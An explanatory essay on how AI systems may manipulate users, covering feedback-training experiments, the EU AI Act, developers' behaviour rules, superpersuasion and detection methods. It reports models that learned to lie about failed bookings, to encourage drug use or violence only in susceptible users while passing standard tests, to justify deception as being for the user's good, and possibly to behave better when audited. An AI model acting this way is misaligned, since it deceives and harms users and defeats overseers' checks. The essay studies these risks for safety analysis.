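If people give high ratings to some of the conversations most likely to distort their judgment, an AI trained on those ratings could learn to produce more of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users.

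In one setting, the AI had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The second tactic resembles that of the cooking AI that talks its user into ordering toast. Formal models predict this incentive to influence users, and here a language model acted on it without being told to.

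In another setting, users told an AI therapist that they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. If they rewarded encouragement, the AI learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The AI learned to identify the susceptible users from their background descriptions and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

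This targeting makes the problem hard to detect. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Adding conventional safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the AI from lying, but the AI then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as misconduct.

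The researchers also let the model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while openly planning to deceive her for her own good. This is weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers. But it suggests that asking an AI whether it means well is a poor safeguard.

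The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment shows that training can lead a model to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many there are or how a real person would respond. The researchers admit that one of their four settings, in which users enjoy the harmful thing they were unsure about and then rate the AI more highly, is unrealistic. The models are also small and now old, although the same behaviour appeared in models from another family with up to 27 billion parameters.

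Later work on a chatbot in public use supports part of the concern. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models predicting users' thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and they often rewarded the final answer but ignored a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This weakens the incentive to seek approval but does not remove it, since predicted approval can still help a reply get chosen.

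Such training could also go wrong in ways other than targeting. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) considers users who want approval for something they did, including some who were at fault. An AI trained to satisfy them might get worse at telling who was at fault, or it might approve of everyone more readily. The second change would make the AI a less honest adviser to all users, though it would not single out vulnerable people.

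Developers usually combine users' ratings with other signals. Anthropic, for example, trained a preference model, which scores replies during training, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 360 invented prompts designed to get an AI to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. A standard preference model may therefore avoid the worst effects of raw ratings without correcting the problem.

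Recommender systems have been learning from users' behavior for longer, and that behavior may differ from what users say they want. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in early 2023 by asking people about posts the algorithm had picked for them and posts from a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts. Those contained more anger and hostility towards the other side, and readers said they felt worse about that side after reading them.

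The audit found a gap between what the feed promoted and what users said they wanted. It compared posts at one moment and did not follow people over time, so it does not show that the feed changed their preferences. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile content but might have shown people more of what their own side thought.

### The European ban on manipulation

Lawmakers and developers can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition, so they have written tests of their own. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers a system only if all of these conditions hold:

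- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

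In the same month, the European Commission published guidelines that distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. Persuasion is open about the system's purpose and how it works, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them free to decide. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show companies how the Commission reads the law.

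*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which commented on the 2023 draft, compares two meanings of "subliminal" from work by Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues. Under the narrow meaning, a person is unaware of the stimulus itself, such as an image shown too briefly to see. Under the broad one, she may notice the stimulus but is likely to be unaware that someone is trying to influence her, of how the influence works, or of its effect on her decisions, values or beliefs. The paper argues for the broad meaning. That would cover far more covert influence, but it could also include much ordinary advertising, so the other conditions would have to rule out more cases.

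The paper also proposes a definition of "informed decision". The person must understand the relevant facts and alternatives, have accurate and sufficient information, be free of manipulative techniques, and know how far the AI is influencing her. But the Act's test is whether a manipulative technique impaired an informed decision, and if no decision made under manipulation counts as informed, the answer is always yes. The definition would be more useful without the requirement to be free of manipulation, because a court could then examine what the person knew and understood.

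The paper's objection that the law protects behaviour but not preferences matters most when a change in what someone likes affects what she does only much later. For example, an AI might spend a year getting her to love free gambling games, and she might not bet money until the following year. A regulator could then struggle to connect her losses to the AI. The final Act kept the reference to behaviour, but it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those that aim to. The ban may therefore still cover a delayed decision if someone can prove the connection.

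The draft made an exception for subliminal techniques in approved therapy if the person had given specific informed consent. For example, a clinic might reasonably hide tiny amounts of a feared food in the meals of a patient who had agreed to the method. The final Act moved the point about medical treatment from the article into its introductory recitals. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* warns that companies could abuse such an exception by writing "therapeutic purposes" into their terms of service, and recommends a licensing scheme for AI therapy.

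### The developers' own rules

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave, and they use these documents to generate training data. Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, discussed here in its October 2025 version. Neither document is a law, and a model may not follow its document reliably.

Claude's constitution says that Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. As a check, the constitution adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

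The Model Spec puts more weight on whose purpose the influence serves. The assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Under a separate honesty rule, it must not mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding.

Both documents forbid deception and manipulation, and both are meant to let users reach their own conclusions. But they emphasise different checks, and an AI could pass one while failing the other. For example, it could be entirely open about pursuing its maker's interests, or it could deceive someone purely for her own good.

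### Three strawberry cases under the rules

None of these texts mentions strawberries, so the table is an interpretation. It assumes that the woman has no allergy and that nobody else is affected.

| Rule | Case 2: open suggestion | Case 3: hidden exposure | Case 4: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed | Not banned, for lack of significant harm | Not banned, for lack of significant harm |
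| Anthropic's constitution | Allowed | Fails the disclosure test | Passes the disclosure test, but probably breaks other rules |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed, if the AI has no agenda | Breaks the honesty rule | Probably breaks the rule against steering |

All three rules permit Case 2, but under the Model Spec the AI's purpose matters too. If the AI recommends strawberries because its owner has too many to sell, it is steering her for someone else's benefit, even if all the reasons it gives her are true. Under the Commission's guidelines, hiding this purpose would also weaken the case that the AI was persuading her lawfully.

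Case 3 meets most of the conditions for the European ban. The AI deceives her about what is in her breakfast, so she can't make an informed decision about eating it, and she eats porridge that she would otherwise have pushed away. But she suffers no significant harm. Adding preferences to the law would not change this result unless lawmakers also dropped or lowered the harm condition. If she were allergic to strawberries, the same porridge could well fall under the ban.

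There is a reasonable case for the high threshold. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking this ban, which would be out of proportion to a trivial deception, and other laws cover food and consumer protection. But the woman in Case 3 objects that the AI made a decision that was hers to make, and she would object even if the porridge did her good. Her complaint can count under both developers' documents even if she wasn't harmed.

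The disclosure test does not rule out the AI's conduct in Case 4, because the AI makes its threat openly, and a threat often works only because the person knows about it. Under the constitution, the objection has to come from other rules. Withholding dessert appeals to her self-interest in a way that has no bearing on whether strawberries are worth learning to like, and the nagging works by wearing her down. Under the Model Spec, the objection is that the AI is pursuing a goal she never set. If she had asked it to be strict with her, the verdict could change.

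The disclosure test also depends on an AI's judgment of what it would be comfortable revealing. The models that Williams and colleagues trained often justified manipulation as good for the user. When the researchers later asked the models to explain their harmful replies, the models tended to defend those replies as harmless. A system with that habit might say it would be comfortable telling the woman about her porridge.

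Under a stricter version, the influence would have to still work if the person knew about it beforehand. The suggestion in Case 2 would pass. The hidden doses in Case 3 would fail, and so would some harmless things, such as a surprise dish from a friend. The woman could allow those by agreeing in advance to be surprised and saying which foods she never wants to be served.

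## Whether a very capable system would erase the difference between arguing and forcing

The selected argument in Case 6 might pass even that stricter test. An AI that predicted the woman well enough could tell her beforehand that it would choose its sentences to win her over, and still find ones that worked.

Some writers on AI safety expect a capable enough system to be able to talk people into almost anything. If they are right, it is unclear whether arguing with someone would still differ from forcing her. The reasoning has four steps:

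1. The AI can predict how the woman will respond to anything it might say.
2. For most conclusions about what to try or want, some set of true statements would win her over.
3. The AI can find that set.
4. So when the AI chooses what to say, it is choosing what she will want. In this respect Case 6 resembles Case 5, where it makes the same choice with a drug.

The first step could be a side effect of building helpful systems. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) point out in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI which learns what people value will inevitably also learn how they behave and where they are irrational. Knowing how people will act makes an AI more powerful whether or not its goals match theirs.

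A reader's comment on the online essay *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI that could simulate a person accurately could try many arguments on the simulation and keep the ones that worked, which would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem. A cruder version would sort people into types and record which arguments work on each.

Existing systems fall well short of erasing this difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI changed more minds than expert debaters did, but about half of the people who initially opposed a position still did not support it afterwards.

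### The arithmetic of selection

The second step doesn't require any single argument to be strong. Suppose there are 50 true things to say in favour of trying strawberries, each with an independent 10% chance of convincing the woman. The probability that all 50 would fail is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. There is therefore about a 99.5% chance that at least one would work, and an AI that predicts perfectly can pick it.

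Suppose there are also 50 true things to say against trying strawberries, each with the same chance of persuading her. The AI would then have about a 99% chance of being able to talk her into whichever conclusion it chose. The result would depend on the AI's aim in all but the remaining 1% of cases, where her own views would settle the matter.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends a lot on the assumptions. The table gives the chance of convincing her with one argument.

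| Assumptions | Argument picked at random | Argument picked by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent arguments, perfect predictions | 10% | 99.5% |
| 10 independent arguments, perfect predictions | 10% | 65% |
| 50 independent arguments, predictions wrong a tenth of the time | 10% | 50% |
| 50 arguments that all fail with 40% of people, perfect predictions | 10% | 60% |
| The same, with predictions wrong a tenth of the time | 10% | 39% |

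Small errors in prediction matter because most of the arguments would fail. On average, 5 of the 50 would work on her. An AI that misjudges one argument in ten would pick out 4.5 of those 5, but also 4.5 of the 45 that would fail, so only half of the arguments it expects to work would do so. If it could make three attempts, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, but hearing a third argument for strawberries might make her wonder what the AI wanted.

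Independence is the least realistic assumption. Someone who dislikes being told what to eat may reject all 50 arguments for the same reason. If 40% of people would reject every argument, the AI can't persuade more than 60%, however many arguments it has. It could also present three of the 50 in sequence, which can be done in 117,600 ways, but most of these sequences would fail with the same people.

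In every row of the table, a single argument convinces 10% of people on average, so measuring each argument's average effect can't show whether a perfect predictor would succeed with nearly everyone or with 60%. To find out, researchers would have to try many arguments on the same people and count how many people resist them all.

### Earlier versions of the worry

In 1981, the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that a strong philosophical argument "forces someone to a belief", whether he wants to believe it or not (quoted in Schmidtz, 2002, *Robert Nozick*). Nozick admitted that the penalty for refusing is weak, since a person who doesn't mind being called irrational can keep his old belief. He joked that philosophers might need arguments so powerful that anyone who rejected the conclusion would die from the reverberations in his brain.

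Writers on AI alignment worry more about an AI that can change the values it is meant to satisfy. One online essay calls this the problem of mutable values and compares it to steering by a compass in a vehicle with its own magnetic field.

Alignment researchers often expect an AI with a fixed goal to resist any change to that goal. That resistance gives no protection here, because an AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever people want can change what they want without changing its own goal. The essay notes that the known ways of changing someone's values drastically, such as terrifying her or forbidding her to think about a subject, usually do visible damage. A rule against damaging people would therefore limit the AI somewhat, but not in Case 6, where the AI does the woman no visible damage.

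An AI could also mislead people while trying to help them. Researchers can find images that look ordinary but fool an image classifier, and there may be arguments that fool people in a similar way. An AI trying to work out what someone most wants might come across an extremely persuasive but wrong argument, without either of them noticing the error.

A 2026 online essay raises the concern that even an aligned AI could entrench a mistake. Suppose developers train an AI to do moral philosophy by asking philosophers to grade its arguments. Training then rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, and nobody has a reliable way to check which of those are correct. The resulting AI could be very persuasive but slightly wrong, and could persuade most of the people who might have corrected it.

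### Certainty without force

A mathematics teacher who proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers knows in advance that almost every student who follows the proof will accept it. Nobody thinks she is forcing them. An influence can therefore be certain to succeed without being force, and the AI's foreknowledge alone does not make Case 6 like Case 5.

But the teacher could not have proved that there are finitely many primes. If there were, her proof that there are infinitely many would have contained a mistake that a careful student could have found. If the arithmetic is right, the AI in Case 6 could have persuaded the woman that strawberries were not worth trying.

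This is a difference in reason-sensitivity. The woman may respond sensibly to each sentence. If the AI had falsely told her that strawberries were in season, she could have checked and rejected the claim. But the AI did not choose its conclusion in response to reasons. If strawberries had been out of season, it would have won her over with another true sentence. In Case 5, reasons play no part on either side, because the drug would work whatever was true of strawberries.

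So Case 6 differs from both the proof and the drug. Nozick's lethal argument is closer to the drug, because it would kill anyone who rejected its conclusion, whether or not it was true.

One complication is that tastes can't be proved right or wrong. There are good reasons to try strawberries and good reasons not to bother, so an honest friend could have argued either way. That someone could have persuaded the woman of the opposite is therefore not, by itself, a sign of manipulation. A better test is whether the adviser would have changed its advice if her circumstances had been different. An honest friend who learned that she had an allergy would stop recommending strawberries, while an AI aiming only for her agreement would look for true statements that made her forget the allergy.

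Reason-sensitivity therefore distinguishes arguing from forcing in principle, but it does little to help anyone tell which is happening. The woman doesn't hear what the AI would have said if the facts had been different. Outside observers struggle even with the simpler task of recognising statements that are true but misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI and human persuaders argued for right or wrong answers. Human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Two standard measures of their agreement came to 0.36 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect.

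In the same experiments, persuaders seldom behaved like the AI in Case 6. Misleading statements appeared in 37% of the AI's conversations and false ones in 51%, but only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. Because the persuaders could also say false things, this is weak evidence about how well a system would do if it had to stick to the truth.

### Changing the AI's aim to see whether people change

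Armstrong proposes a more practical test in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*. He suggests that a learning process is honest if people's final values do not depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. If small changes in the AI's aim lead to large changes in what people end up wanting, the AI is probably manipulating them.

Suppose the AI can score up to 10 points by satisfying someone who likes strawberries, and up to 8 by satisfying someone who likes cherries. If it can change the woman's taste, it will make her like strawberries. The testers then double the points for satisfying a cherry lover, to a maximum of 16. An AI that can change her taste will now make her like cherries, while one that can't will keep serving whatever she already likes, because the new points don't affect which fruit satisfies her.

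Armstrong found a serious flaw in his own test. The test catches an AI that turns people into what he calls "engineered fanatics", who have the particular values that suit the AI. But the AI might turn the woman into a yes-woman who agrees to anything it suggests. It would do this under many different scoring rules, so changing the points would not change how she ended up. She would pass the test as unmanipulated, although the AI had changed her more thoroughly than in any of the six cases.

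The test also needs to account for requests. In Case 1, the woman's final taste depends on the AI's aim, because the AI would have acted differently if it had been aiming at cherries. But she gave the AI its aim, so the testers should keep her request fixed and vary only the AI's other goals.

With that adjustment, the test partly draws the distinction in principle. It also makes manipulation detectable, but only by someone who can change the AI's scoring rule and run the system again on real or simulated people, which the woman can't do from inside a conversation.

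### People may be hard to change

The argument would also fail if people resisted influence well enough. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interests. The comparison is somewhat reassuring about tastes. Parents know far more than their two-year-olds and choose what to serve them, but in the tasting trials they usually increased the children's liking for a vegetable only modestly, and pressing children to eat tended to backfire.

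The AI's arguments in Case 6 get the woman to start the tastings, much as a clever adult can often get a child to take a first bite. The tastings then have to change her taste. If 99.5% of people agree to the tastings and the tastings work for half of them, the AI changes the tastes of just under 50% of people. The drug in Case 5 has no such gap between agreement and result. But preferences that rest mainly on beliefs, such as a preference for one political party, may be easier to change by argument, so the strawberry example could be falsely reassuring.

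People may also learn to resist. In a conversation described in *slightly super persuasion will do*, a friend of the essay's author argued that society adapts to new tricks and pushes back, unlike software, which can be working normally one minute and hacked the next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that some people are harder to persuade than others, so a system that tries to recruit someone risks revealing part of its plan. That risk offers protection against a system that makes mistakes, but a perfect predictor would avoid the people who were going to refuse.

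Resistance also has a downside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people who know AI can argue well for anything may become stubborn and sceptical of arguments in general, and so lose much of the benefit of accurate advice. If 40% of people ignore every argument for strawberries because an AI made it, many of them will also ignore an AI that correctly tells them to see a doctor.

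People's resistance affects how often an influence succeeds, but it doesn't distinguish arguing from forcing or let an observer tell which is happening. A drug that worked on only 60% of people would still bypass those people's judgment. Resistance is still useful because it gives people and institutions more time to notice what a system is doing.

### Opposing advisers

If one AI can find the best case for strawberries, a second could find the best case against them. The best-known version of this idea is debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges. Irving, the first author of the original proposal, explains its advantages in his interview with Clearer Thinking. Someone who asks an AI for the best paper on a subject can't read all the others to check the answer, but she can ask a competing AI to find a better one. If it fails, that is some evidence that the first answer was right.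 A competing AI could also point out the weakest part of an argument, so the judge can focus on it.

The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, worried that the debaters would learn to exploit the judge, for example by making her feel like a bad person for believing something. Irving replied that a single AI trained on human ratings can already learn such tricks, and that a second AI can at least point them out. He thought debate would be an improvement for models of a given ability, but acknowledged that it also lets developers train more capable models, which may offset some of the added safety.

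The interviewer's worry applies to any system trained to win arguments. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI debater that plans a case, selects evidence and answers the other side. The paper warns that training a system to change a judge's mind can conflict with accuracy, transparency and respect for autonomy. It adds that sourced evidence can make a case look more legitimate than it is. This second risk is particularly relevant to Case 6, where every sentence would pass a fact-check.

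If two advisers are equally capable, neither can decide the outcome alone. That restores a balance of power, but the woman's decision might then depend on which adviser spoke last or was funnier. Debate works best where one side can expose a false claim. On the question of strawberries, the second adviser can still help by mentioning what the first left out, such as the rash she got last time or how small the average gain in the tasting trials was.

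The advisers may not be equally capable, however, because manipulation is easier to train than protection against it. A developer can check whether people came to accept the intended view and reward the system when they did. Training a system to protect people requires a reliable way to tell manipulation from useful information, which nobody has. The woman could block all outside messages, but then she would also miss the good arguments.

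An opponent can also influence the AI that protects her by influencing her. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* describes two people who each use an AI to help make vaccines during a pandemic but want different proportions of two types. Each AI learns its goal from its own user. One user's AI may then gain by influencing the other user, so that her AI learns a goal that better suits the first user. Similarly, if another company's AI persuades the woman that she wants strawberries every day, her own assistant will learn this from her and help her buy them.

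Opposing advisers help detect when an AI is forcing rather than arguing, and they are the only remedy discussed here that the woman can use herself. They let her see which facts the first AI omitted, even though she can't see why it chose the ones it gave. They don't separate arguing from forcing in principle, since both advisers could be choosing their sentences only to win.

### Three claims that need different evidence

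The argument about capable systems can lead to three different conclusions:

- There is no difference between the selected argument and the drug.
- There is a difference, but the person cannot detect it.
- There is a difference, but only the people who build the system could verify it.

The first has the least support. It requires near-perfect prediction, true statements that would win the woman over to almost any conclusion, and nobody to change her mind afterwards. The drug works without any of these. An AI limited to true statements also can't argue for some conclusions. For example, it can't tell a woman who is allergic to strawberries that they are safe for her. And in Case 6 the woman comes away with reasons she can repeat to a friend, who may notice what is missing, whereas the drug gives her a new liking with no reasons to discuss.

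Greater capability would weaken these protections but would not erase the difference between arguing and forcing. An AI that could also predict what the friend would say could prepare her for it. People could still criticise the AI's reasons, but fewer could do so successfully.

The second claim is well supported if it means she can't detect the difference from the speech alone, because two AIs could say the same words to her for different reasons. She could ask the AI whether it chose its sentences because they would win her over. If it says only true things, it can't deny having done so, though it could change the subject. But she has no independent way to know that it is truthful. Even an honest answer might not stop the argument from working, as in the example of the AI that announces its method in advance.

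The third claim is partly right. Builders can change the AI's aim, rerun a conversation and see which signal the system uses to choose among possible replies. In the experiment on changing people's minds, a second model scored draft replies by how much they would change someone's mind. The researchers knew how the AI chose its replies, but the participants had no way to tell.

An outside auditor could also pose as 1,000 users with different circumstances, including some who have good reasons to avoid strawberries. If the AI recommended strawberries to all of them and gave each one a different true reason, that would show its advice didn't depend on their circumstances. A capable system might recognise the audit and behave better during it, but it might do the same during its builders' tests. Builders also don't necessarily understand the systems they build. The models that learned to target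 susceptible users from simulated ratings did so without instructions, and standard tests missed it. People with access to the system have better evidence than its users do, but they may still be unable to verify why it said what it said.

### An AI with no target for her tastes

If detection is this difficult, it may be better to limit what the AI tries to do. For example, it could have no target for the woman's tastes unless she sets one. It could tell her about strawberries, but would not count it as a success if she came to like them, or as a failure if she didn't.

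Nozick, quoted by Schmidtz, described a similar ideal for philosophy, a book that guides readers without forcing them to accept anything, so that each moves "only where he is ready to". Such a book would not convince everyone and isn't meant to. Irving's preference for AI assistants over more independent systems supports a similar approach. He thinks designers should, where possible, avoid having to specify human values in detail. He also wants systems to help people reflect a little further than usual and then stop, because very long chains of reasoning are more likely to go wrong.

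An AI can have no target and still predict what a person will choose. A doctor may know that her patient will choose surgery once he hears the survival rate, and she should still tell him. But the AI must not decide what to say based on whether it predicts the woman will agree. It could still predict whether she will understand a sentence, and leave out facts she already knows.

Even then, selection could return. The AI can't tell her everything, so it needs a rule for choosing among true statements, and developers usually improve such rules with user feedback. People may give better ratings to answers that make strawberries sound exciting. They may also find a sentence clearer when they agree with it, in which case a rule that favours clear sentences will partly favour persuasive ones. Training would then have moved the AI's choices in one direction, even though nobody had given it a target.

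The effect is hard to see in a single conversation. Suppose the AI gives each user five facts, and each fact is equally likely to be for or against strawberries. About 3% of users will hear nothing against them. If training raises the chance of a favourable fact to three in four, about 24% will. Each one-sided list could be true, and the balanced system could also have produced it. An auditor with records of several hundred conversations would easily notice the difference.

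The order of facts can matter too. In a later book, which Schmidtz also quotes, Nozick described an experiment on judging people's heights. Those who estimated how far someone was above five feet arrived at lower heights than those who estimated how far he was below six feet. Nozick thought that approaching a subject through somebody else's ideas has a similar effect. If the AI begins by asking which variety of strawberry the woman would like to try first, it makes her less likely to refuse, even if it then gives her a balanced list.

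Developers could reduce these effects by fixing the selection rule before the AI knows anything about the user. For example, the AI could always give the three most important considerations on each side and then answer questions. Developers could also prevent the part of the system that predicts agreement from passing information to the part that writes the reply. Both measures would make the AI less useful. A standard list would include price even for a woman who grows her own strawberries, and a system that couldn't anticipate her reactions might be tactless.

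Another proposal, from the 2026 essay about well-meaning but mistaken AI, is to penalise a system in training when it convinces people of something provably wrong. Its author doubts that the method would work as it stands. It would also do little in the strawberry example, because nobody can prove that a person is wrong to try strawberries or wrong to leave them alone.

In Case 1, the AI does have a target for the woman's taste, because she asked it to help her like strawberries. It can reasonably choose the recipes and varieties she is most likely to enjoy. But if she says after the fourth tasting that she wants to stop, the AI should drop the target too, and not use what it has learned about her to work out what to say to keep her going.
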